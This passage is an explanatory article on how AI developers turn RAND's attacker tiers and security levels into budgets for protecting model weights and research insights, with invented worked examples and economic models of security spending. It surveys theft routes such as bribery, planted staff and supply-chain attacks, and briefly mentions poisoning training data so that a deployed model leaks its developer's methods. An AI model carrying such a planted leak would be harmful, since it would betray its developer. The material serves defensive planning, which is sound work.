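# How AI labs turn attacker models into security budgets and control priorities

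## The assets, the attacker tiers and the security levels

An attacker model describes how many opponents a system has to withstand, how skilled, rich and patient they are, and what access they start with. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, use these descriptions to decide how much to spend on preventing theft and which protections to install. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, provides a widely used vocabulary for this by sorting attackers into five tiers and defences into five matching security levels. By the time it appeared, several developers had published policies promising stronger security as their models grew more capable. These policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but lacked concrete plans for security measures. RAND tried to supply that detail by reviewing the literature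 and interviewing about thirty experts, including government security staff and senior people at AI companies.

### What there is to steal

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts, using a vast amount of computation, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The weights are very large matrices, totalling terabytes for a frontier model, and are mostly stored in specialised data centres. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a group that works on defences against the most capable states, noted in her talk *Security* that the weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

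Weights are attractive to thieves because one file holds the result of every expensive input. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and those figures leave out much of the research behind the models. A thief avoids all of these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring and retrain it for new purposes, and nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2024 RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

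Model weights are easier to protect because the file is so large, and terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Most users also need only the model's answers, so a developer can provide them through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate it. Once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, guarding its own copies achieves nothing.

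Algorithmic insights, a different kind of asset, are knowledge of how to build and train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, includes among them new architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running a model cheaply. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so it can't be protected by locking up a single file. It can also be very small. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

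Weights and insights also differ in what the thief gains. Stolen weights are one working model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. One example, from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had a lasting advantage in making models, but no model to run. Using that advantage requires chips, data and engineers, so an insight is worth far more to a rival laboratory or a state than to a criminal, unless the criminal finds a buyer. The advantage can be large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

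### Five tiers of attacker

RAND calls its tiers operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 definitions, and the figures below come from there.

| Tier | Typical case | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
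| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or, for an insider, far fewer means but real access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
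| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A tier describes an operation, not a group. A skilled gang that sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets is running an OC1 operation. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. So a developer needs to consider how badly a state wants its model, as well as whether that state has good hackers.

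The budget column covers only the specific operation. It excludes the tools and footholds that attackers in the stronger tiers paid for long before. RAND notes that once a state has the infrastructure, one more attack costs it much less than the whole capability did. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND treats the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between them.

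Unlike the other tiers, OC3 covers two very different opponents, criminals and insiders. An insider is someone to whom the organisation has given access, such as a senior researcher with a grievance. Insiders may have little money or hacking skill and still be able to do what ten outside professionals cannot. RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the controls (the individual security measures) overlap only in part. OC3 is therefore too coarse for a developer that worries about only one of them.

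Discussions of the stronger attacker tiers also often mention zero-days and supply-chain attacks. A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found or dealt with, so the defender has no fix to install. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target gets from outside, such as equipment, a service or an open-source library.

### Five security levels

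Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker tier with the same number. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" all or most attackers of its tier. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that one could plausibly claim the system stops most OC5 operations.

**SL1** is roughly the security a company gets from a modern cloud provider and ordinary good habits, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving new staff basic security training.

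**SL2** applies current best practice across the whole organisation. Weights stay on servers, not laptops, and staff use hardware login keys for sensitive work. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

At **SL3**, the developer assumes that the attacker may already be inside, or may know something the developer does not. Authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer runs a programme to detect and deter insider threats.

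**SL4** no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Hardware enforces an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. Confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is working on it, protects the weights while they are in use.

Under **SL5**, developers keep the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection, and supervise all physical access. In 2024 RAND judged this level out of reach. It expected developers to need new hardware, and probably help from the national security community.

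The levels are cumulative, so a developer that wants to move from SL2 to SL4 must also implement every SL3 control. Some requirements also grow with each level. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a stronger attacker is more likely to know a way through any one layer that the defender doesn't. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A lab with strong network defences can still lose its weights if it has forgotten a second copy on a less secure server.

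RAND calls its benchmarks preliminary, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use that word for the framework in 2026. The 2024 study did not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed about basics at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Developers therefore have more reason to rely on the lists for the lower levels than on those for the top two. Work to turn the levels into proper standards has begun. The agenda of a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard", and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft for the top level.

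### The same scheme for algorithmic insights

For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker tiers and listed 44 attack vectors, or distinct routes to the asset. They took 38 from the earlier work on weights. Five of the six additions involve watching or listening to people: surveillance from outside the organisation, surveillance from within it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and learning from former employees. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that the deployed model leaks information it has absorbed about the developer's methods.

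The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add to the weight levels. ISL3, for example, includes the SL3 controls by default. A developer may still aim for different levels for the two assets. In the study's example, a company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights aims for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The ISLs rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. ISL1 adds little to the weight controls. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 formalises this with named compartments and lists of authorised members, and bans personal devices from AI research. At ISL4, the developer separates compartments cryptographically and imposes strict rules on international travel, so that even a planted employee should reach only one area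 of knowledge. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Remote work on the protected insights is also banned, and the measures include on-site living quarters.

These restrictions affect conversations and working habits, whereas weight security mostly limits access to a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect a sharper conflict with productivity. Their evidence for this is thin, because the study's twenty experts were mostly specialists in security and human intelligence, and only one was listed under AI research. Security specialists are better placed to judge which controls would stop a spy than how those controls would affect a research team.

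### What the levels leave open

Neither study specifies which level a developer should choose. RAND treats this choice as a separate judgement that depends on what the model can do, whether its capabilities threaten national security, and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. They do not estimate the damage from a theft or rank the controls within a level.

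In 2024, RAND singled out eight urgent steps, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. It also generally advised developers to finish one level before investing in the next. But a developer that expects OC4 attackers still faces a list of well over a hundred measures, from automatic screen locks to hardware caps on outgoing data. RAND's tables include no costs for these measures, no estimates of how much expected loss each would prevent, and no order of priority within a level.

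## From an attacker tier to a ranked list of controls

A developer can turn RAND's tiers into a spending plan in six steps. It classifies its assets by the harm their theft would cause, chooses the attacker tier to stop for each asset, and lists the attack vectors that tier can use. It then identifies which of those vectors its current defences leave open, estimates the cost of closing them, and ranks and funds the controls. RAND's published work helps most with listing the vectors.

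### Classifying the assets

Models within one company can need different protection. RAND envisions developers setting security measures by each model's assessed risk, and applying those measures by default to potentially dangerous models that nobody has assessed yet. Thiergart and colleagues extend the list of critical assets beyond weights in their draft standard for SL5. They start with "covered models", which have passed a threshold the developer sets, and add research and software that would help a rival build something comparable, inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model, and outputs that an attacker could use to copy one.

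An asset's class determines how staff may work with it. Under the draft, systems with direct access to the weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and cryptographically signed code and don't allow interactive programming. Researchers can still try out unreviewed code on the wider internal network, provided it runs in a confined environment. They couldn't do this if the developer put everything in the top class. The class also affects building requirements, which the draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the developer wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research.

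The SL5 Task Force also has five sensitivity levels for jobs rather than assets. The developer assigns each position a level based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the developer also interviews the employee and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

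Duties also increase with the level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. A developer can therefore use its classification of assets to count the people it must vet and monitor, and budget for them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the most capable states, and leave open whether governments would have to help.

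### Choosing the tier to stop

For frontier developers, this choice often depends on a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A more capable model can do more harm if stolen, and it attracts more skilled thieves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal arrangement as an if-then pair. The developer picks a measure of risk and a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the model reaches a set value on the risk measure, the safeguards must reach a matching value on theirs. If they can't, the developer should pause development or deployment until they do.

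Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the "then" half very differently in the policies they had in force in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale, recommending security levels from about SL2 to about SL4 for several thresholds. It reserved SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. A security team can look up a recommendation like this in RAND's table, because SL4 means stopping OC4.

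Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, part of a scale separate from RAND's, instead described the attackers it aimed to stop. It covered most attackers but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can request access to the systems that process weights. The insider exclusion also covers some outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. Anthropic promised that a later standard, ASL-4, would stop theft by states, but had not yet specified it. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

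OpenAI set a "High" security standard in its Preparedness Framework without naming the attackers it should stop, and put off defining a "Critical" one. A security team working from this document would have had to guess which attacker tier to plan for. The thresholds for Critical were steep. One way for a model to cross the AI research threshold was to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

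Outside graders found the link between threshold and safeguard weak across the industry. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and their matching safeguards, the median was 17%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion in that category would have reached only 39%. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Without such a statement, an outsider can't check whether SL3, say, is enough for a given threshold.

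The graders also criticised phrases such as "as appropriate" and promises to develop safeguards later. Such wording could matter in law, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate. The scores have limited meaning because Stelling and colleagues graded published commitments, not practice, so a lab with excellent but unpublished security could score badly. They also looked more at whether a commitment existed than at whether it was good.

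Threshold policies also assume that a developer can reach the required security level by the time its model crosses the threshold. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force expects that, on the present path, AI will cross the thresholds for automated AI research before any developer reaches SL5, the top level.

### Reading RAND's feasibility table

Once a developer has chosen an attacker tier, it can look up what attackers in that tier can do. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories and ranging from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and scored each one for each attacker tier. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Bribery, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5.

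Each of these percentages applies to a single operation against an average technology company at SL1. Where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the scorers assumed that the target has that defence. "Success" means that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other attacks are still needed to obtain them. The scores also allow for the attacker's willingness to try, given the cost and the risk. For OC3, which combines criminal gangs and insiders, the score is for whichever is better at the attack in question.

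So the table does not contain probabilities of theft, and a developer can't calculate one by multiplying scores along a chain of attacks, because each score already includes the attacker's ability to carry out the earlier steps. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. If each operation has a 30% chance of success, five independent operations have an 83% chance of at least one success. Even a vector with a score of 1 can be dangerous, since ten independent attempts at 10% each have a 65% chance of at least one success.

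Counting the scores shows how the problem grows with the tier.

| Attacker tier | Vectors scored above 1 | Vectors scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

The list nearly doubles between OC2 and OC3, where bribery, extortion, wiretaps and physical access to machines come in. OC4 adds only eight more, among them job candidates whom the attacker has planted and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from things like a machine's electromagnetic emissions. But 16 of the 29 vectors already open to OC3 also become easier. A developer moving its target from gangs to states therefore has to strengthen many controls it already has, as well as buy new ones. (RAND's text counts eight vectors that only OC4 or OC5 can use. The table has nine, because military takeover scores above 1 only for OC5.)

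RAND also used the scores to assign controls to security levels. It placed controls against each attack vector at the lowest level whose attacker tier scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so controls against it start at SL3. Planted job candidates first score above 1 at OC4, so controls against them start at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with its experts to account for interactions between controls and for layers of backup. The rule is a crude way to set priorities because it calls for a control at a given level if an attack has a 21% chance of success but not if it has a 19% chance, regardless of what the control costs.

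### Why the scores are the weak point

RAND's scores come from the judgement of 32 interviewees. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security roles. Six were government security specialists, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts first gave their estimates. In later rounds RAND showed them provisional scores and asked for corrections, then held workshops where they could argue in person. It disregarded claims that known cases contradicted. Some experts answered with ranges or comments, so the published scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages.

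RAND had few alternatives, because it knew of only one or two leaks of leading models, far too few to estimate frequencies from. But the method has weaknesses that matter for a budget. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, so a single score may reflect only a few people's views. The table also gives one number per cell without a range. Showing people provisional scores tends to keep their answers close to those scores, although RAND partly countered this by asking experts to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong.

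The experts also agreed least where the controls are most expensive. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical attacks, supply-chain attacks and human spying. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and how many zero-days a state has ready to use. They mostly agreed that the answers for attacks specific to AI systems were unknown.

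RAND gives several reasons to think the scores are too low. Most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Estimating an attack's cost doesn't avoid the problem, because a state can reuse tools it has already paid for.

The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as likely to change very rapidly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the newest AI systems may now rival some of the best-resourced hacking groups. If so, the low scores for amateurs (OC1) and opportunists (OC2) are probably out of date, especially for finding zero-days, where RAND gave them a 1 and a 2. The table is still useful as a checklist of what to defend against, but a one-point difference in the OC5 column is too small to justify moving money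 from one control to another.

### Finding the gaps and costing the controls

The developer next compares the list of vectors with its own defences. It has to rescore the vectors because RAND's figures describe a company at SL1, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, a developer that wants to stop OC4 would begin with the eight vectors that become feasible at that tier, then turn to those where a state does much better than a gang. The scores for wiretaps and for ready access to many zero-days both rise from 2 to 4 between OC3 and OC4, and the score for stealing a less secure copy of the weights rises from 3 to 5. A general rating like SL3 doesn't show which of these vectors a particular lab has already closed, so the lab has to test its own systems.

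Attaching costs to controls rather than vectors makes sense because one control may close several vectors and one vector may need several controls. Each control's cost should include staff time and slower research as well as the purchase price.

A developer's ranking depends on the criterion it uses. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for the whole field, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. For importance, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. None of these three was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security resources came first and specifications for red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to test it,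 came second. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

These priorities are for a whole field, so a lab can't simply adopt them as its own. The rankings also came from expert scores, and three authors disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming. The difference between the lists is still useful, because it shows that the measures that matter most against states tend to be expensive, so a lab that ranks by value for money will keep postponing them.

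### A worked example

Suppose a lab has four open vectors and, for each, one control that would close it completely. One attacker tries to steal the weights each year, and a theft would cost the lab $100 million. Each percentage is the chance that an attacker who uses that vector gets the weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Open vector | Control | Yearly cost | Theft chance, OC3 | Theft chance, OC4 |
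|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less secure copy of the weights | Move every copy to monitored servers | $2 million | 30% | 60% |
| Bribed employee | Require two people for access to weights | $4 million | 15% | 55% |
| Compromised software library | Inspect and rebuild all outside code | $6 million | 5% | 50% |
| Device planted in the data centre | Guard and inspect all hardware | $8 million | 1% | 45% |

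An attacker who finds one route closed can try another, so a lab can overestimate its protection if it ranks controls simply by dividing each percentage by the cost of the control. Against OC4, a lab with $12 million that bought from the top of this ranking would secure the copies, then require two people for access, then inspect outside code. It might add up the percentages and report that it had dealt with 165 of 210 points, or 79% of the risk. But the attacker could still plant a device, so the chance of theft would have fallen only from 60% to 45%.

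A more careful lab would assume that the attacker always takes the best route still open, and would recalculate after each purchase.

| Controls in place | Total yearly cost | Theft chance, OC3 | Theft chance, OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | 60% |
| Secured copies | $2 million | 15% | 55% |
| Plus two-person access | $6 million | 5% | 50% |
| Plus inspected code | $12 million | 1% | 45% |
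| Plus guarded hardware | $20 million | 0% | 0% |

The lab can find the best combination of controls against OC3 by buying one at a time. Securing the copies reduces expected loss by $15 million and costs $2 million. Two-person access reduces it by another $10 million and costs $4 million. Code inspection would reduce it by $4 million but cost $6 million, so the lab doesn't buy it.

The same procedure stops at the same place against OC4, but there it gives the wrong answer. The first two controls save $5 million each, which is more than they cost. Code inspection would also save $5 million but costs $6 million, so the lab rejects it. Guarding the hardware would save nothing, because the attacker would use the software library instead. The lab stops after spending $6 million, with a 50% chance of theft. Buying the two remaining controls together would cost $14 million and save $50 million.

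The procedure fails because the state has several almost equally good routes, so closing any one of them mostly redirects the attack. When an attacker can switch routes, the lab has to compare combinations of controls. Four controls allow only 16 combinations, but 20 allow more than a million, so a real lab needs a way to group them. RAND's security levels are one ready-made grouping, although a lab that buys a whole level may also pay to close routes it doesn't have.

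The full set is also worth buying only if the lab finishes it. Suppose that guarding the hardware reduces the chance that an attacker plants a device but doesn't eliminate it. The full set, at $20 million, is then a better choice than the two-control plan, at $6 million, only if it brings that chance below 36%.

Real attackers don't always switch routes so freely. If the OC4 attacker picked one of the four routes at random and gave up on finding it closed, each control would be worth buying on its own, and the simple ranking would work. An attacker might also try all four routes at once. If those attempts were independent, the chance of theft would start at 95%. Securing the copies would lower it by only seven percentage points, while closing the last open route would lower it by 45. An amateur who has found one exposed password is more like the attacker who gives up. An OC4 operation has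 a hundred people from several professions and a year to spend, so it can change routes or try several together.

Some controls avoid part of the problem because they work against many attack routes at once. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data leaving the systems that hold the model weights, to prevent theft over the network even if other measures fail. Such a limit could hinder an attacker who came in through a software library or a bribed employee's login, but not one who carried a disk out of the building.

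RAND's scores are too coarse to show which of several similar routes an attacker would prefer. In the example, each OC4 route is five percentage points better than the next, while each RAND score spans 20. A lab with only estimates this coarse should treat routes with the same score as equally open and budget for the controls against them as one purchase.

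## Economic models of how much to spend

The last example started from a list of controls and their prices, but economists usually start by asking how much a firm should spend in total to protect something valuable. Gordon and Loeb gave the standard answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which models one firm protecting one asset over one period. The model leaves out attackers who adapt and harm to outsiders, both of which change the answer a great deal for an AI developer.

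### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb describe the firm's position with two numbers. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack would succeed against the firm's existing defences. The potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The firm therefore expects to lose vL if it buys no further protection. Spending an extra z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v).

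They assume that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum removes it completely. The firm's net gain from spending z is then:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

This gain is largest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar reduces it by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing extra.

To get an actual budget, the firm needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb work through two families:

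S₁ = v / (az + 1)^b, with a > 0 and b ≥ 1

S₂ = v^(az + 1), with a > 0

In both families, a higher value of a means that money buys more protection. The best budget for the first family is z = ((abvL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1) / a, which rises with the asset's vulnerability, v. For the second family, the best budget rises and then falls as v increases. With a = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the firm should spend money only if v is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the asset is already safe enough, and above it each dollar achieves too little. Gordon and Loeb's example of an asset too vulnerable to be worth protecting is a firm's plan to sell one of its business units. So many people could leak the plan that even mild secrecy costs too much. An algorithmic insight that hundreds of researchers know may also be too expensive to protect.

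The model's best-known result is that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss. This is easiest to derive for the second family, because S₂ can be rewritten as v × e^(−kz), where k = a × ln(1/v), so every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives z = ln(kvL) / k. Dividing by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(x) / x, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e when x = e. For the first family, the highest possible share is (b/(b+1))^(b+1), which is 25% when b = 1 and approaches 37% as b grows.

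### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every S that meets their assumptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later paper on using the model, reports that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the limit to a large class of functions. In these functions, no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

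The limit can fail outside that class. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the function S = v(1 − z/m)^k, in which spending m removes the risk completely. He showed that the best budget can then come close to 50% of the expected loss, and that this result holds even when the function is adjusted to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. Without a technical requirement about smoothness, the share can approach 100%. For example, if spending $2.9 billion would completely remove an expected loss of $3 billion, and each dollar reduced that loss by the same amount, the firm should spend the whole $2.9 billion.

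According to Willemson, the first counterexamples came from Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption that returns fall from the start. In one of Hausken's cases, each extra dollar achieves little at first, then more, and then less again. The best budget is then zero for assets with low vulnerability and jumps to a substantial sum once vulnerability reaches a certain level. The lab with four open routes in the earlier example got similar returns from spending against OC4.

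The limit also fails when fixed costs are large, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. If a firm's expected loss is vL, a fixed cost F adds F/vL to the share of that loss it should spend, provided that spending is still worthwhile. If a lab expects to lose $3 billion and has to pay $1 billion for a secure building before any other control works, that adds 33 percentage points. The 37% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for a firm that can add protection in small steps, but a poor one for a lab deciding whether to prepare for state attackers.

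### A worked case for model weights

Suppose three labs are each certain to be attacked, with a 30% chance that the attack succeeds and a $10 billion loss if it does. Each lab's expected loss is $3 billion. The labs differ only in the cost of halving their risk, which is $100 million for Lab A, $2 billion for Lab B and $4 billion for Lab C. All these inputs are invented.

With the simplest function, S = v / (az + 1), spending 1/a halves the risk, and the best budget is z = (√(avL) − 1) / a. For Lab A, 1/a is $100 million and avL is 30, so the lab should spend (√30 − 1) × $100 million, or about $448 million.

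| Lab | Loss counted | Best budget | Chance of theft afterwards | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $448 million | 5.5% | $2.45 billion |
| B | $10 billion | $449 million | 24.5% | $551 million |
| C | $10 billion | $0 | 30% | $0 |
| C | $100 billion | $6.95 billion | 11.0% | $19.0 billion |

Labs A and B should spend almost the same amount, yet B is more than four times as likely to lose its weights. The best budget is small both when protection is very cheap, because a little money is enough, and when it is very expensive, because it isn't worth buying much. It is largest, at $750 million, for a lab that can halve its risk for that sum. So an outsider who knows only a lab's security budget can't tell how safe its weights are.

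Lab C should spend nothing because its first dollar reduces the expected loss by only 75 cents. A lab facing stronger attackers is likely to be closer to Lab C's position, since it needs more expensive controls for the same reduction in risk. A purely commercial calculation could therefore lead a lab to buy good protection against criminals but give up on defending against states.

### Harm to outsiders

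The table's last row adds $90 billion of harm to people outside Lab C. Economists call such harm an externality, because it doesn't appear in the accounts of the firm deciding how much to spend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that stolen AI models threaten society as well as the developer's business.

Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added externalities to their model in 2015. The method is the same, but L is larger because it includes losses to others. If society would lose $100 billion, it gains from having Lab C spend about $7 billion, although the lab's own best budget is zero. That spending would reduce the lab's own expected loss by only $1.9 billion, leaving it about $5 billion worse off. Better information about the threat wouldn't close this gap, because Lab C has made no mistake about its own interests. In *The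 Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned that externalities may lead private firms across the economy to underinvest rationally.

The gap is smaller where protection is cheap. If Lab A counts the full $100 billion, it should spend $1.6 billion instead of $448 million, which would lower its risk from 5.5% to 1.7%. Lab A already has good commercial reasons to protect itself, but not to spend as much as would be best for society. Lab C would spend nothing without a subsidy, a legal requirement or liability for the damage.

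Courts can make a firm bear some of the harm that a breach causes to others. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to estimate how large these external effects are and how much of them the legal system makes firms bear. Liability for stolen model weights is limited because a company can't pay more than it is worth. The prospect of a $100 billion judgment gives a $20 billion company no more reason to spend on security than the prospect of a $20 billion judgment.

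If a rival used stolen weights to offer the same service more cheaply, part of the lab's lost profits would go to the rival and its customers, so society's loss could be smaller than the lab's. The case for spending beyond the private optimum therefore depends on misuse, damage to national security and weaker incentives for research, and nobody has a reliable dollar figure for these.

### Attackers who respond

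Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant, so their attacker doesn't try harder when the defences improve or the target becomes more valuable. In contest models, both attacker and defender choose how much to spend. Hausken (2006), for instance, treats hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates as competing with the firm for its assets.

In a very simple contest model, the chance of theft equals the attacker's spending divided by both sides' combined spending. If the weights are worth a ninth as much to the attacker as to the lab, the lab does best by spending 9% of their value to the lab, and the chance of theft is 10%. If both sides value the weights equally, the lab should spend 25%, and the chance is 50%. If the attacker values them three times as much, the lab should spend only 19%, and the chance rises to 75%. The lab's best budget rises with the attacker's interest until both sides value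 the weights equally, then falls. A lab that spends less as states become more interested may be responding sensibly to its own incentives, but it leaves everyone else at greater risk.

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) instead has the defender move first. The attacker sees the improved defences and then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker c and has the same independent chance of success, s. One success is enough to win a prize worth G. The attacker stays away if s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when G is much larger than c. The paper calls the spending needed to lower s to that threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

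Before that point, better defences can provoke more attacks. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the prize and the possible loss are both 10, each attempt costs 1, and the initial chance of success is 75%. The attacker's effort rises until the defender has spent about 2.15, then falls, reaching zero at 6.88. The defender may thus have to spend more than two-thirds of the possible loss to prevent the attack. In other cases, they find that the best budget can approach the whole loss.

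The same method changes the answers for the invented labs. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $10 million, RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation, and the weights are worth $1 billion to it. Lab A has spent $448 million and lowered its risk to 5.5% per attempt. The attacker's best plan is about 31 attempts, which together have an 82% chance of success. To deter the attacker, Lab A has to lower the risk per attempt below 1%, which costs about $2.9 billion. This is worth the money because, with no extra spending, Lab A has a 97% chance of losing $10 billion.

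Lab B would have to pay $58 billion for the same deterrence, so its best budget is zero. The Gordon-Loeb calculation gave the two labs almost identical budgets, but allowing the attacker to try again raises the other lab's budget more than sixfold and cuts Lab B's to nothing. Ebel and Mitra find more generally that a defender should pay for full deterrence, spend a moderate amount or spend nothing, depending on its initial vulnerability, and that a small change in vulnerability can abruptly shift the best choice.

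The 82% figure is probably too high for a real lab because it is based on independent attempts, which implies that the defender learns nothing from failed ones. A lab that catches an intruder can fix the flaw and look for others like it. But RAND found that advanced intruders often stay hidden for years, which limits how much this learning reduces the risk.

### Making theft cost more than it yields

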